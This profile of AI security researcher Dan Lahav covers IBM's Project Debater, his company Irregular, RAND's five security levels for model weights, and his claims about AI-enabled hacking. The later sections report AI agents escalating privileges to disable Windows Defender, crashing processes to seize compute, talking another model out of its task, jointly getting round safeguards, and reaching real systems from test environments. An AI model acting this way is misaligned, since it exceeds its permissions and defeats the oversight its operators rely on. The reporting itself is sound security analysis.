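# Dan Lahav on securing AI model weights and on AI-enabled hacking

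## From debating machines to AI security: Lahav's career and company

Dan Lahav is an Israeli AI researcher and the chief executive of Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of new AI models for the firms that build them. He founded it with Omer Nevo, its chief technology officer. With five others, Lahav also co-wrote a 2024 report for RAND, an American research institute, on how AI companies can protect their models from theft. His views carry weight largely because Irregular's staff work on models that have not yet been released to the public. The Information names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the companies that have hired Irregular. Lahav also earns his living from the problem he describes, and his company contributed to it in 2026, when customers' models reached real companies' systems from Irregular's test environment.

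A thief would most want an AI company's model weights. These are the numbers, often many billions of them, that a model acquires in training and that hold its abilities. Anyone who copies the files containing them and has enough hardware can run the model without its maker's limits, and the maker cannot take the copy back. The concern is greatest for frontier models, which match or exceed the most capable models of their time. A frontier model from 2023 is therefore ordinary by the standards of 2026.

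Testers often use capture-the-flag exercises to measure how well a model can hack. Human security specialists have long used these exercises for training and competition. The model receives a target system and some tools, typically a command line, and has to break in and retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. Marking is easy because a model that has not broken in should be unable to produce the flag. The exercise takes place in an evaluation environment, a network of machines that can imitate a real organisation's systems and should have no route to the outside world.

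Lahav reached this field through competitive debating and research on language. According to Ynetnews' *Meet the gatekeepers of AI*, a late-2025 interview with both founders, he holds the highest individual rating in the history of the World Universities Debating Championship, and Nevo is a former world champion. The two met at debating events at Tel Aviv University. Lahav's speaker biography for RAISE Summit, a technology conference, lists graduate degrees in computer science and bioinformatics from the same university, where he lectures and has won an award for outstanding teaching three times. He had earlier served in Unit 81 of Israeli military intelligence. After his studies he joined IBM's research laboratory, which was building a machine that could debate.

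### Project Debater

Project Debater was the third of IBM's "grand challenges", after the chess computer Deep Blue and the quiz-show system Watson. A large team worked on it for more than six years. In February 2019 the system debated Harish Natarajan, an expert human debater, before an audience in San Francisco, with 15 minutes to prepare. Bar-Haim, Kantor and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Project Debater APIs* as a collection of components, each with one narrow job. At the time, IBM's researchers had to split the task into parts and collect labelled examples for each. A large language model can now write a whole speech from a single instruction.

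The work began with argument mining, the automatic search for arguments in ordinary text. Project Debater drew on about 400 million newspaper articles, or some 10 billion sentences. One component looked for claims, which are short general statements for or against the proposal under debate. Another looked for evidence, defined as research results or expert opinion. IBM trained the evidence detector on 200,000 labelled examples, and 95% of its top 40 candidates were real evidence. A third component decided which side each argument supported, and if it was wrong, the system could end up arguing for its opponent. It was right 92% of the time on a benchmark. These figures describe the components IBM offered to outside users in 2021, and some may be better than those for the system that ran on stage in 2019.

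The system's second source of material was the kind of argument that fits many subjects, which debaters use when they must speak at short notice on an unfamiliar one. If the proposal is to ban something, for instance, they can warn of a black market. Bilu, Gera and colleagues, including Lahav, tried to list these arguments in *Argument Invention from First Principles* (2019). They defined 37 recurring themes, each with a pair of opposing claims, and matched them by hand to 689 debate proposals. At least one theme fitted 87% of the proposals.

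It is less clear from their data whether human debaters argue this way. Annotators found the matching claims in 66% of the cases they checked in recorded speeches, but speakers nearly always implied the claim, and stated it outright in only 5% of cases. Three of the themes are also so general that they fit almost any speech, and without them the 66% drops to 39%. Automatic matching can also make mistakes. In Scientific American's *AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too*, Noam Slonim, who co-led Project Debater, gave the example of a ban on internet cookies, which nobody expects to create a black market as other bans might.

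Mining finds far more arguments than a speech can hold, so the next job was to tell good arguments from bad ones. Lahav co-authored two papers on this problem. The first, *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (Toledo, Gretz and colleagues, 2019), used 6,300 arguments. The second, *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (Gretz, Friedman and colleagues, 2019), used 30,497. For the second paper, 280 contributors, most of them paid crowd workers, wrote arguments of 35 to 210 characters for and against 71 contested proposals, such as the abolition of capital punishment. Ten annotators then answered a yes-or-no question about each argument: would they recommend that a friend use it as it stands in a speech on the topic, whatever their own opinion of the topic?

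Ten yes-or-no answers give only a coarse score, and some annotators are more careful than others. Each annotator therefore got a reliability value, the average of that person's agreement with others who had judged at least 50 of the same arguments. An argument's score is the summed reliability of those who said yes, divided by the summed reliability of everyone who judged it. If an annotator with a reliability of 0.2 says yes and two with 0.1 each say no, the argument scores 0.5, whereas a plain head count would give it 0.33. On this scale, the argument against payday loans that "the interest rates are too high and trap people in debt" scored 1, while "i think the same as you, they should ban" scored 0.09.

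People disagreed a good deal about quality. Average agreement between annotators was 0.12, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but it was 0.83 when they only had to say which side an argument was on. The quality scores were still informative. When the authors asked people to pick the better of two arguments, the choice matched the scores in 66% of pairs whose scores differed by 0.25 or less, and in 90% of pairs whose scores differed by 0.5 to 0.75.

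Gretz and colleagues then trained BERT, a language model that Google had released in 2018, to predict the scores, using 49 topics for training and 15 others for testing. Its predictions correlated with the human scores at 0.52, compared with 0.21 for a method that ranked longer arguments higher. Part of what the model failed to predict was disagreement among the annotators. When the researchers randomly split each argument's ten annotators into two groups, the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.42. On the best and worst tenths of the arguments, the model's correlation with the human scores rose above 0.7.

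The program next had to turn the selected arguments into a speech. In the version that IBM later offered as a service, it keeps strong arguments for the side it is arguing and groups them under a few key points. It writes a paragraph for each key point from the best matching arguments, rephrasing them slightly and adding connecting text. The idea of key points comes from another paper Lahav co-wrote (Bar-Haim, Eden and colleagues, 2020). *From Arguments to Key Points* found that a few key points usually cover the vast majority of a crowd's arguments on a topic.

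According to Slonim, answering an opponent was the hardest part. IBM's existing speech recognition turned the opponent's words into text. The system had already prepared a list of points the other side might make, so it searched the text for signs of them and gave a prepared reply to any it found. *Out of the Echo Chamber* (Orbach, Bilu and colleagues, 2020), which Lahav also co-authored, examines a related problem. Given one speech, a program had to distinguish speeches that answered its arguments from those that merely took the opposite side. The researchers collected 3,685 speeches for the purpose, and every algorithm they tried did worse than human experts.

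In 2021 the team published a paper on the whole system, "An autonomous debating system", in *Nature*. The team tested the system on about 80 topics, with human audiences as judges. It did respectably, though Slonim told *Scientific American* that it remained "somewhat inferior on average" to expert human debaters. In the live debates, the audience voted before and after, and the side that gained more votes won. Project Debater lost to Natarajan on that measure. In another debate, on telemedicine, it moved nine people to its side. Audiences also said which speaker had taught them more, and Project Debater beat its human opponents on this almost every time.

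Lahav was one researcher on a big team. Ynetnews credits him with helping to develop the system and with a paper that made the cover of *Nature*. He is a middle author on each of the five component papers above, which cover argument quality, stock arguments, summaries and rebuttal. The 30,497-argument dataset has seven authors, four of whom are credited with equal contributions, and Lahav is not one of those four. A more recent paper, *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025), treats Project Debater as earlier work on simplified and shortened debates.

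He later led a project with the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. In *A Search Engine for Discovery of Scientific Challenges and Directions*, Lahav, Saad Falcon and colleagues (2021) looked for sentences in COVID-19 papers that report a problem or gap in knowledge, or that suggest something worth investigating. Four annotators with biomedical backgrounds labelled 2,894 sentences. Keywords were a poor guide because a sentence about a destroyed virus, for example, contains a negative word but does not report a problem. The best model's F1 scores were 0.78 for problems and 0.77 for suggestions. F1 combines the share of a model's finds that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. The team applied a model trained on these labels to 550,000 papers and built a public search engine on the results. In trials with 19 researchers and clinicians and more than 70 queries,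 the search engine was better than PubMed, the standard biomedical search tool, at finding problems and suggestions.

### From Pattern Labs to Irregular

Lahav told Ynetnews that his "obsession" with AI "started with debate". He wanted to see whether a machine could take part in reasoned argument. He says he and Nevo founded the company because they concluded that laboratories trying to build ever more powerful models would need a security partner with comparable research strength that could judge before release whether a model was safe. Nevo had the longer security record. He had spent 12 years in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, where he headed cyber sections. He later founded and sold a start-up, then set up a team at Google to detect wildfires from satellite images.

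They founded the company as Pattern Labs in November 2023, according to the founders' interview. Calcalist's *Secret AI startup Irregular surfaces with $80M to test artificial intelligence limits* gives the same year. The company mostly sells research. AI developers pay it to attack their models, measure what the models could do in an attacker's hands and suggest defences. Separate projects of this kind grew into a product called Voyager, which connects to a developer's own systems and runs simulated attacks while a model is still in development. Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security* describes controlled simulations that test, among other things, how far people could misuse a model in cyber operations.

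Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Irregular*, written by an investor with a financial stake in the company, adds that the British government and Anthropic use SOLVE, the company's method for scoring the difficulty of hacking challenges. It also says that OpenAI's safety documents for o3, o4-mini, GPT-5 and GPT-4 cite the company's tests. The inclusion of GPT-4 is probably a mistake, because OpenAI published that model's safety document in March 2023, eight months before Pattern Labs existed.

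Irregular has a few large customers. Ynetnews reported in late 2025 that the company was profitable, with revenue of millions of dollars a year. Most of that came from AI developers whose models Irregular examines, such as Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the report, and some came from governments, including Britain's, and the European Union. Nevo said fewer than 20 organisations worldwide had such problems, but expected the number to grow to 200 and eventually 20,000.

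The company worked largely out of public view until 17 September 2025, when it appeared under its new name and announced $80 million in funding (Irregular, 2025). Two American venture capital firms, Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures, led the investment, joined by Swish Ventures and Assaf Rappaport, the chief executive of the security company Wiz. The sum combined a seed round and a Series A, which Lahav said came a few weeks apart. Wilson Sonsini (2025), the law firm that advised the company, confirmed that the funding had closed.

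A year later, on 23 September 2026, Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026) reported that Thrive Capital and Greenoaks Capital were leading a new round at a much higher valuation of $1.5 billion. By then Irregular had 50 employees. Nevo said that the summer's bad publicity over the test-environment incidents had not damaged the business. Irregular did not answer the newspaper's questions about the round, which was not yet final, so the amount and the list of investors could still change. No report that the round had closed seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so the valuation remains provisional.

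## The RAND report on protecting model weights and its five security levels

Lahav co-wrote RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* and its 2023 interim version. His co-authors on the 2024 report, Sella Nevo, Ajay Karpur, Jeff Alstott, Yogev Bar-On and Henry Bradley, were all at RAND, while Lahav was at Pattern Labs. The six do not say who did what, so the framework should be credited to all of them. Sella Nevo, the first author, is a different person from Omer Nevo, Lahav's co-founder.

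The authors wanted AI companies and governments to share terms for discussing how well a company protects its models. In 2023 Anthropic and OpenAI each published a policy promising stronger safeguards for more dangerous models. Such policies often named the attackers a company should be able to stop but did not yet include concrete plans for stopping them.

### Why the weights come first

An AI company has other secrets, such as its training data, its source code and the design of its models. RAND (2024) prioritized the weights partly because they are the product of what the company spends on everything else. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Someone who steals the weights avoids that cost, but still needs the model's design, which the weights may reveal, and has to pay to run the model, which RAND estimates at under half a cent per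 thousand tokens (words or pieces of words).

The authors also thought that companies had a better chance of protecting weights than other secrets. The weights of a frontier model fill terabytes, so they are harder to take than a design idea, which an engineer can memorize. Many employees need to know the design, but few need to read the weights in full. Training data often comes from the public internet, so the company never had sole control of it.

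Lahav gave his own version of the argument in *The AI Security Landscape*, a talk with Sella Nevo in Paris in February 2025. Lahav explained why security matters, and Nevo described the RAND framework. Lahav began with the models' commercial value, then argued that AI was becoming a matter of national security, which would attract more sophisticated attackers. His main point was that "you can't be safe if you're not secure." Anyone who gets hold of a model can fairly easily remove many of its safeguards, he said, so a company could solve every safety problem and still lose the benefit if a hacker stole the model.

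This makes security necessary but not sufficient for safety, and only for models whose makers keep the weights private. Nobody needs to steal weights that a company has already published, and the RAND report leaves such models out. In a joint interview for SecurityWeek's *AI Weights*, Lahav and Sella Nevo claimed more narrowly that theft removes "a huge barrier" to recreating a model and using it however the thief wishes. SecurityWeek also discussed the separate danger of attackers secretly altering the weights, but the RAND report covers only theft and copying.

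Lahav told the Paris audience that the strongest states are decades ahead of private industry in hacking. Sella Nevo supported this with the example of electromagnetic radiation from computers, which can reveal what a machine is processing. A researcher named Van Eck published the technique in 1985, but several governments had been using it since the Second World War. The example shows that such a lead is possible, though Nevo acknowledged that it doesn't show how large the lead is today. Lahav also said that China directly employs more than 100,000 hackers, a figure he credited to interviewees from the intelligence community. The RAND report puts the number at more than 175,000, based on remarks by the director of the FBI, and both figures are rough.

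### Five classes of attacker

The RAND report draws on published sources and interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. It lists 38 attack vectors, distinct ways an attacker could get closer to the weights, ranging from guessing passwords to bribery and military takeover. A method normally made the list only if someone had used it successfully in the real world. Some newer attacks on AI systems qualified if most of the experts who commented on them thought they were likely to work.

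They then sorted attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time and money behind a single operation. The table's last two columns give the scores for one easy method and one that only states are likely to manage.

| Class | People | Time | Budget, up to | Social engineering | Side-channel attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | 3 | 1 |
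| OC2: professional opportunists | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | 4 | 1 |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | 5 | 1 |
| OC4: standard operations by leading state agencies | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | 5 | 2 |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the strongest states | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | 5 | 3 |

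A score of 1 means an attack has up to a 20% chance of success. Each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80%. The scores are for attacks on an average technology company with only basic security, and an attack counts as a success if it brings the thief closer to the weights.

Social engineering means tricking people into giving up access, for instance with a fake email. The experts gave even an amateur a 40–60% chance of succeeding at it. A side-channel attack reads information from a machine's physical traces, such as the radiation Van Eck described. The experts gave everyone below the level of a state agency a 20% chance or less of succeeding at this, and the strongest states only 40–60%.

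OC3 awkwardly combines criminal gangs with disgruntled employees. An employee has far less money and expertise than a gang but may already have access to sensitive systems. The report groups them because defending against each costs about the same, although the defences only partly overlap.

### Five levels of protection

Each security level, from SL1 to SL5, is meant to stop the attackers of the matching class. For each attack, the authors asked which class was the first with more than a 20% chance of carrying it out. They normally put the defence against that attack in the matching level, then revised the lists with the experts. Each level also includes the defences from all the levels below it.

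SL1 is ordinary office security, such as antivirus software, a second login step and a log of who has opened the weights. At SL2 a company keeps weights only on servers, never on laptops, and pays an accredited outside firm to try to break in. SL2 does not cover threats from insiders, although the authors call these one of the biggest risks at that level.

SL3 deals with insiders mainly by making the weights hard to copy, even for people who work with them. Staff use software that lets them run or adjust the model without reading the files. No more than 20 people may make copies, and employees with access to the weights go through extensive screening every six months. The company also needs two independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely.

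At SL4 the weights sit on physically separate machines, and the company occasionally tests its employees' integrity. At critical points it no longer relies on software alone but builds the protection into hardware. The number of independent security layers rises to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. An SL5 company also keeps the weights on a completely isolated network, except for the copies that serve customers. It buys hardware and software only from extremely reliable suppliers or makes its own.

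The 2024 RAND report defined SL5 cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations by the strongest states. It said that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that companies would probably need help from the national security community to reach it. SecurityWeek reported that the necessary measures could take five years to put in place.

The limits on outgoing data at SL3 and SL4 rely on the large size of the weights, which makes them slow to copy. Suppose a model's weights fill 2 terabytes and the only way out is a connection capped at 1 megabyte per second. A thief would need about 23 days of continuous copying, which gives the company time to notice. RAND proposes much tighter caps. One option at SL3 lets researchers run any code on the weights if the total output stays below, for example, 1% of the weights' size per year. SL4 applies a cap of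 perhaps 5% a year to all continuous connections and enforces it in hardware. For the 2-terabyte model, 5% is 100 gigabytes a year, so copying everything would take 20 years. Researchers could still do some of their work through such a slow connection because a person reads only about 100 bits per second.

But a thief may not need the whole file. Models still work reasonably well when each weight is rounded to 4 bits, and for some designs a quarter of the weights might be enough for dangerous abilities. "Securing AI Model Weights" therefore advises companies to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth the size of the file. In the example that leaves 200 gigabytes, which a thief could copy in a little over two days at 1 megabyte per second, or in two years under the 5% cap. The experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly harmless to normal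 work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

They agreed much more about confidential computing, which keeps data in a protected part of the hardware even while the machine is using it. The technology was not ready for production use on AI chips in mid-2024. Pattern Labs later wrote a paper with Anthropic on confidential inference, which applies the idea to running a model for users.

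### Who uses the levels

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of the company's safety policy, cites the RAND levels and recommends a security level for each dangerous ability that a model might acquire. For models that could contribute to severe harm through weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or manipulation, the company recommends "Security Level 2+", its own addition, which combines SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. It recommends SL3 for models that have substantially sped up AI development, and SL4 for a model that could replace any of Google's teams working on AI capabilities at similar cost. It does not recommend SL5 for anything.

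Google DeepMind's reasoning on cyberattacks differs from Lahav's. It accepts that well-resourced states might want to steal a model that is very useful to hackers, which Lahav treats as a reason for stronger security. But it expects automated defences and social adaptation to limit the damage, and concludes that more security is probably not worth the harm to innovation. The policy's recommended levels are also not firm commitments, because it allows a lower level in some cases, for instance if the company's protection matches what others apply to similar models.

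Other companies have policies that resemble the RAND scheme. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with published safety policies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Both published the first versions of their policies before RAND's final report, and RAND designed its levels to fit policies of this kind. Similarity between an AI company's levels and RAND's is therefore only weak evidence that the company borrowed them.

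The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project to write a technical plan and a standard for SL5, the top level. Its more than 50 participants include decision-makers at AI laboratories, data centre operators and chip suppliers. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo proposes a national effort in the United States with the same goal. Lahav said in Paris that many laboratories worried about the cost of reaching SL3, SL4 or SL5. He and Nevo had made some preliminary estimates, but he thought the field needed much more work on how much productivity laboratories would lose by reaching these levels.

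### Objections

The scores come from expert opinion. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, and the authors describe the results as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than a true average. Some details are also inconsistent. Nine attack vectors in the table of scores get a 1 for every class up to OC3, but the text puts the number at eight in one place and about a dozen in another.

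The authors defend their use of expert judgement by pointing out that successful spies rarely publish their methods, so counting known attacks would underestimate what states can do. That is a good reason to consult experts, but it does not make their judgements accurate. The authors also discarded opinions that contradicted documented cases. The experts largely agreed about weak attackers and about SL1 and SL2, but their views on SL4 and SL5 ranged from the claim that SL3 measures would stop everyone to the claim that no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. The framework's judgements are therefore least certain for the attackers who worry Lahav most.

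Companies may also treat the levels as a checklist and neglect weaknesses that are not on it. "Securing AI Model Weights" warns that its lists of measures are neither a complete standard nor a compliance scheme. Google DeepMind quotes that warning and adopts only the goal of each level. This avoids box-ticking, but it lets two companies claim SL3 while taking quite different measures. A separate RAND study of how regulators enforce security in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries found that effective schemes also need capable institutions, checks on compliance and means of enforcement. The five levels provide none of these, so a company's own claim to have reached one is hard to assess.

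Heavy spending on security can be worthwhile even if the strongest states can still get in. *Securing AI Model Weights* says that standard products and practices could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. But even the strongest states can mount only a handful of OC5 operations, whereas they can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year. A company at SL4 would still be exposed to the few largest operations, but it should stop most of the others, along with criminals and most insiders.

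Distillation is harder to answer, because a rival who trains a model on a stronger model's outputs never touches the weights. The authors still included it among their 38 attack vectors. They estimated a 20–40% chance of success for criminal groups and ordinary state operations and 40–60% for the strongest states, but warned that these figures could change quickly. In Paris, Sella Nevo mentioned OpenAI's recent claim that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used distillation to build its best-known model.

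At SL3, RAND recommends watching for unusual patterns of questions and suspending accounts that appear to be distilling a model. RAND considered these defences less reliable than most of its other measures. A company that sells access to its model has to give customers the model's outputs, so it could protect the weights perfectly and still lose much of their value to distillation.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the RAND framework from model weights to the techniques that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. Sella Nevo and Bradley co-wrote it, but Lahav did not. It lists 44 attack vectors, compiled with the help of 20 experts. Six are new, including former employees, people looking over a researcher's shoulder and conversations designed to draw out secrets. Some of the most valuable ideas are so compact that they could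 leak through an overheard phone call.

Such ideas matter because, between 2012 and 2023, better techniques halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, whereas a thief with the computers, data and engineers needed to use a stolen technique can improve every model they build afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore consider some techniques strategically more valuable than any single model.

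Their main remedy is to divide the knowledge so that few people know all of it. At the highest level, this would mean banning remote work, restricting travel and possibly housing staff on site. Protecting weights is much less intrusive, which supports the 2024 report's argument that weights are easier to defend but does not show that they are always the most important asset. Google DeepMind recommends no more than SL3 for models that speed up AI research, partly because it expects the gains to come from combining models with a company's working methods, which a thief would not get with the weights.

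## Lahav's claims about AI in cyberattacks, and the evidence for them

In Paris, Lahav also argued for guarding frontier models because they might help someone build weapons, including cyber weapons. Most of his public claims about AI-enabled hacking date from late 2025, shortly after Irregular announced its funding. Several are based on demonstrations in the company's own simulated networks.

### Switching off security software

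Lahav's earliest claim about AI in cyberattacks concerned endpoint security, the antivirus and similar software that runs on a company's computers. According to Sequoia Capital, he said at an early meeting that AI would soon get past such software without human help, then showed an example from a test environment. The meeting took place before Sequoia announced its investment in September 2025.

He described a demonstration of this kind in Sequoia Capital's *Securing the AI Frontier*, a podcast interview from October 2025. Irregular had simulated a company's network and set up an AI agent as a storage assistant that could read and summarise files. A simulated attacker with access to the company's internal chat told the agent to download a file. The agent lacked permission, and Microsoft's Windows Defender blocked the download. But the agent gained administrator rights and disabled Defender,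 and could then download the file. Lahav stressed that the security software was real but the network was a "toy environment". He did not expect many such attacks on real companies yet, but thought they were likely within one to three years if defences did not improve.

Lahav did not name the model, say how often it succeeded or explain how well the simulated network was protected. Administrators can often switch off security software, so the demonstration is better evidence of the agent's ability to gain extra rights than of any flaw in Defender. A human attacker also began by telling the agent to succeed at all costs, so the demonstration is evidence that outsiders can turn a company's agent against it, but not that an agent would turn on the company unprompted. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* lists endpoint evasion among the parts of an attack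 that are becoming automated, which supports the general trend Lahav described.

### People first, models later

In an interview on 18 September 2025, the day after the funding announcement, Lahav described people misusing models as the near-term danger, according to TBPN Digest's *Dan Lahav on Irregular's emergence from stealth* (2025). He was particularly worried about biological and chemical attacks. He regarded models that cause harm on their own as a more distant risk, and secondary for the time being.

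A month later he told Sequoia Capital that criminals could already use models to defraud elderly people on a larger scale. He distinguished this from extreme harm, such as an attack that took down several parts of America's critical infrastructure at once, cutting whole cities off from the grid and stopping hospitals from working. Models could not yet do that, and he thought this left time to measure their abilities and develop defences. He warned that imposing costly defences too early would do damage by slowing innovation.

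One of Lahav's own stories from late 2025 does not fit this order well. He told Ynetnews that a company had just called Irregular to the United States because an AI had brought down all its internal systems. The agent had been working on a cyber defence task without enough computing power, so it first tried to obtain more, then crashed the processes around it to free some up. The company is unnamed and the story comes only from Irregular, but if it is accurate, a model had already damaged a business without any attacker directing it.

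### Agents that influence each other

Another simulation paired two frontier models from different developers on a critical security task. Lahav said in the October interview that after a while one model decided they had worked enough and convinced the other that both should take a break. He called this social engineering and suggested that the model had picked up the habit from text on the internet.

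Ynetnews later published a more dramatic version in which a powerful AI "managed to break into a weaker AI" by persuasion. In Lahav's version, neither model broke into anything, and he did not describe either as weaker. Ynetnews also reported that a model stuck on a hacking exercise had emailed the organisers for help. Lahav had told that story too, but he said the email failed because the model had invented the address.

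The models in the first story abandoned a task. It would be more serious if one model could persuade another to ignore a safety rule, but there is less public detail about that. TBPN Digest reports Irregular's claim that it was the first to document, in a controlled environment, one AI "jailbreaking" another (getting it to ignore its restrictions). In CTech's *We’re aiming to build the next Palo Alto Networks or CrowdStrike* (2026), Lahav and Nevo jointly described two agents that recognised that safeguards were limiting them and together found a way around them.

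These anecdotes suggest that such behaviour can happen, but do not show how often. They also do not show whether persuasion caused it, because a model may stop early or break a rule without encouragement. To find out, researchers would have to run the same task many times with and without the other model's messages.

Lahav concluded that companies would need a new kind of security for AI systems that interact. He said a company reaches this point sooner than it may expect, for instance when one agent summarises documents and another grades the summaries. He advised companies to begin by treating agents as a possible insider threat, giving each an identity and limiting what it can access. He considered this only a first step, because existing monitoring software was not built for agents that change how they communicate or notice that someone is watching.

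Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, had suggested that companies might need 100 security agents for every agent doing other work. Lahav agreed that agents should watch other agents, but thought developers could build more defences into the models themselves than Huang assumed. Irregular would profit from either approach.

### Spotting unusual behaviour

Lahav also predicted that anomaly detection would have "a big problem very soon". This software learns what activity is normal on a network and raises an alarm when something departs from it. An employee who copies thousands of files at night stands out, for example, because employees rarely do that. But if an AI agent does the same job differently each time, the software has no reliable pattern of normal behaviour to compare it with.

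*Deception and Detection*, an article in the journal *International Security*, is much more optimistic about detection because AI models excel at recognising patterns. Lawfare adds that larger organisations have more to lose but also more data, which tends to make their detection models better. Both arguments are about detecting intruders, whereas Lahav was talking about a company's own agents. More data helps a detector only if past behaviour predicts future behaviour, and agents' behaviour may change too quickly for that.

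Lahav's own remedy still depends on recognising patterns. Irregular records what happens inside and around a model during simulated attacks, and he proposed using the recordings to train programs that recognise attacks directly. Such programs do not need a description of normal behaviour, but they may miss attacks unlike those in the recordings. In August 2026, Globes' Hebrew edition reported that experts had warned that existing monitoring tools were failing to stop the most powerful models (Trabelsi, 2026). The warnings support Lahav's general complaint about monitoring, but they are not specifically about anomaly detection.

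### What a hacking score means

Irregular's test results reach the public mainly through system cards, the safety documents that developers publish with new models. Lahav pointed Ynetnews to the company's work on GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 2.5, but was cautious about GPT-5.1 because of confidentiality agreements. Irregular says its evaluations typically involve thousands of simulations and take 48 to 72 hours, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026).

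A success rate means little unless the reader knows how hard the tasks were, so Irregular uses SOLVE to score their difficulty. For example, a model that solves 90% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones would score 50% on a test with equal numbers of each, but 82% if nine in ten tasks were easy. According to Sequoia Capital, SOLVE has been used to vet the risks of Claude 4.

Lahav said that at the start of 2025 even the best models could not combine several weaknesses in a website into a useful attack without human help, but by October they sometimes could. He said they had also become better at working out where they were in a network, and that GPT-5 was significantly better at several of the skills an attacker needs. He still slept easily, he said, because the attacks remained fairly unsophisticated. He expected further gains from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards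 for success, but thought they would come less smoothly than in coding or mathematics because security tasks are messier.

Solving a capture-the-flag exercise shows that a model can carry out an attack on a target built to be breakable. A real target may have no weakness the model can find, and its defenders may notice the attempt. Real attackers also usually have a more specific aim than getting in. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*, which is unconnected to Lahav's company, argues that AI agents are rapidly getting better at breaching systems but may make it harder to achieve a particular aim against a particular target. High scores are therefore better evidence of danger from opportunistic criminals than from a state pursuing a chosen victim.

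A low score can also be misleading. If a model succeeds in 20% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who can try ten times has an 89% chance of at least one success. But an operation that needs five successive steps, each with an 80% chance of success, succeeds only about a third of the time, and one failure might alert the defenders. Models may also behave differently in tests than in real operations. The model that tried to email the organisers had recognised that it was in a competition.

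### The claims in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. EconoTimes describes the breach as separate from the cases in which models reached real systems from Irregular's test environment, one of which happened in January. Willison (2026) also pointed to a report by Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx that in May OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, which distributes software written in the Ruby programming language, and that OpenAI had not disclosed the attack.

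These events bear out Lahav's view that the abilities he saw in simulations would soon matter outside them. He had expected this to take one to three years, but it took less than one. The events are weaker evidence for his claim about endpoint security, because an attack on an online service does not have to involve the security software on employees' computers. Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm* (2026) gives some support to his concern about agents influencing each other, reporting that developers' agents had coordinated attacks.

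The events fit poorly with his view that models acting on their own would become a danger later. Globes wrote in September that nobody had documented a dangerous autonomous attack without human involvement, and that most of the incidents had caused no damage. People set up the tests at Irregular and gave the models hacking tasks, but did not intend the models to attack real companies. Such incidents fall somewhere between Lahav's two categories, deliberate misuse and a model pursuing its own aims.

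The evidence on deliberate misuse was less dramatic than his ranking might suggest. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* found that attackers had mostly used AI to refine abilities they already had. The Russian group APT28, for example, built AI into malware called LAMEHUG, but the security company CrowdStrike saw no meaningful increase in its effectiveness or sophistication.

Lahav does not appear to have publicly reversed his ranking in 2026. He and Nevo told CTech that cybersecurity was becoming a problem of controlling AI systems themselves. In September, Nevo told Globes that the company worked to keep humans in control when models behaved unpredictably. These statements emphasized control more than Lahav's September 2025 interview had, but he had already said in October 2025 that security might soon become an issue of "reliability and control".

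The number of publicly recorded software flaws has grown for years. Attackers exploit only a small share of them, but if that share stays the same, the number of exploited flaws rises with the total.

If AI makes the total grow faster, that would support Lahav's claim that models have become much better at finding weaknesses, but it would not show whether attackers or defenders benefit more. Both search for weaknesses, and security improves when defenders find and fix them first.

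### Whether defenders gain as much

In Paris, Lahav said AI could serve both offence and defence. According to Irregular's summary of the 2026 essay *The End-State Fallacy*, he is optimistic about the long run, when AI might eventually check every line of code and fix weaknesses before attackers could exploit them. The fallacy is to assume that the next few years will look like that. He argues that, for now, AI is strengthening attackers faster than defenders. He proposes a strategy called Differential Defensive Cyber Acceleration, which would aim to speed up defence in particular.

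One reason to expect such a gap is cost, because the most powerful AI increasingly needs a lot of computing power to run (CNAS, 2025). A defender with 1,000 systems has to protect all of them, while an attacker can pick ten. With equal budgets, the attacker can spend 100 times as much on each. Another reason is that many organisations adopt new defences slowly. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) says that some well-equipped companies may be able to use AI to prove mathematically that their software is free of certain flaws. But many others depend on old software, have too few security staff and struggle to follow best practice.

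*Deception and Detection* argues instead that defenders have more to gain from automation, because attacks require creative deception, which AI models struggle with. This is most plausible for difficult operations against well-defended targets. It is less plausible for attacks on a small company running outdated software, which may not take much creativity. CSET concludes that there is no single answer to which side benefits more, because attackers and defenders have too many different goals. Lahav's warning about the next few years is therefore strongest for poorly defended organisations.

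### Red lines

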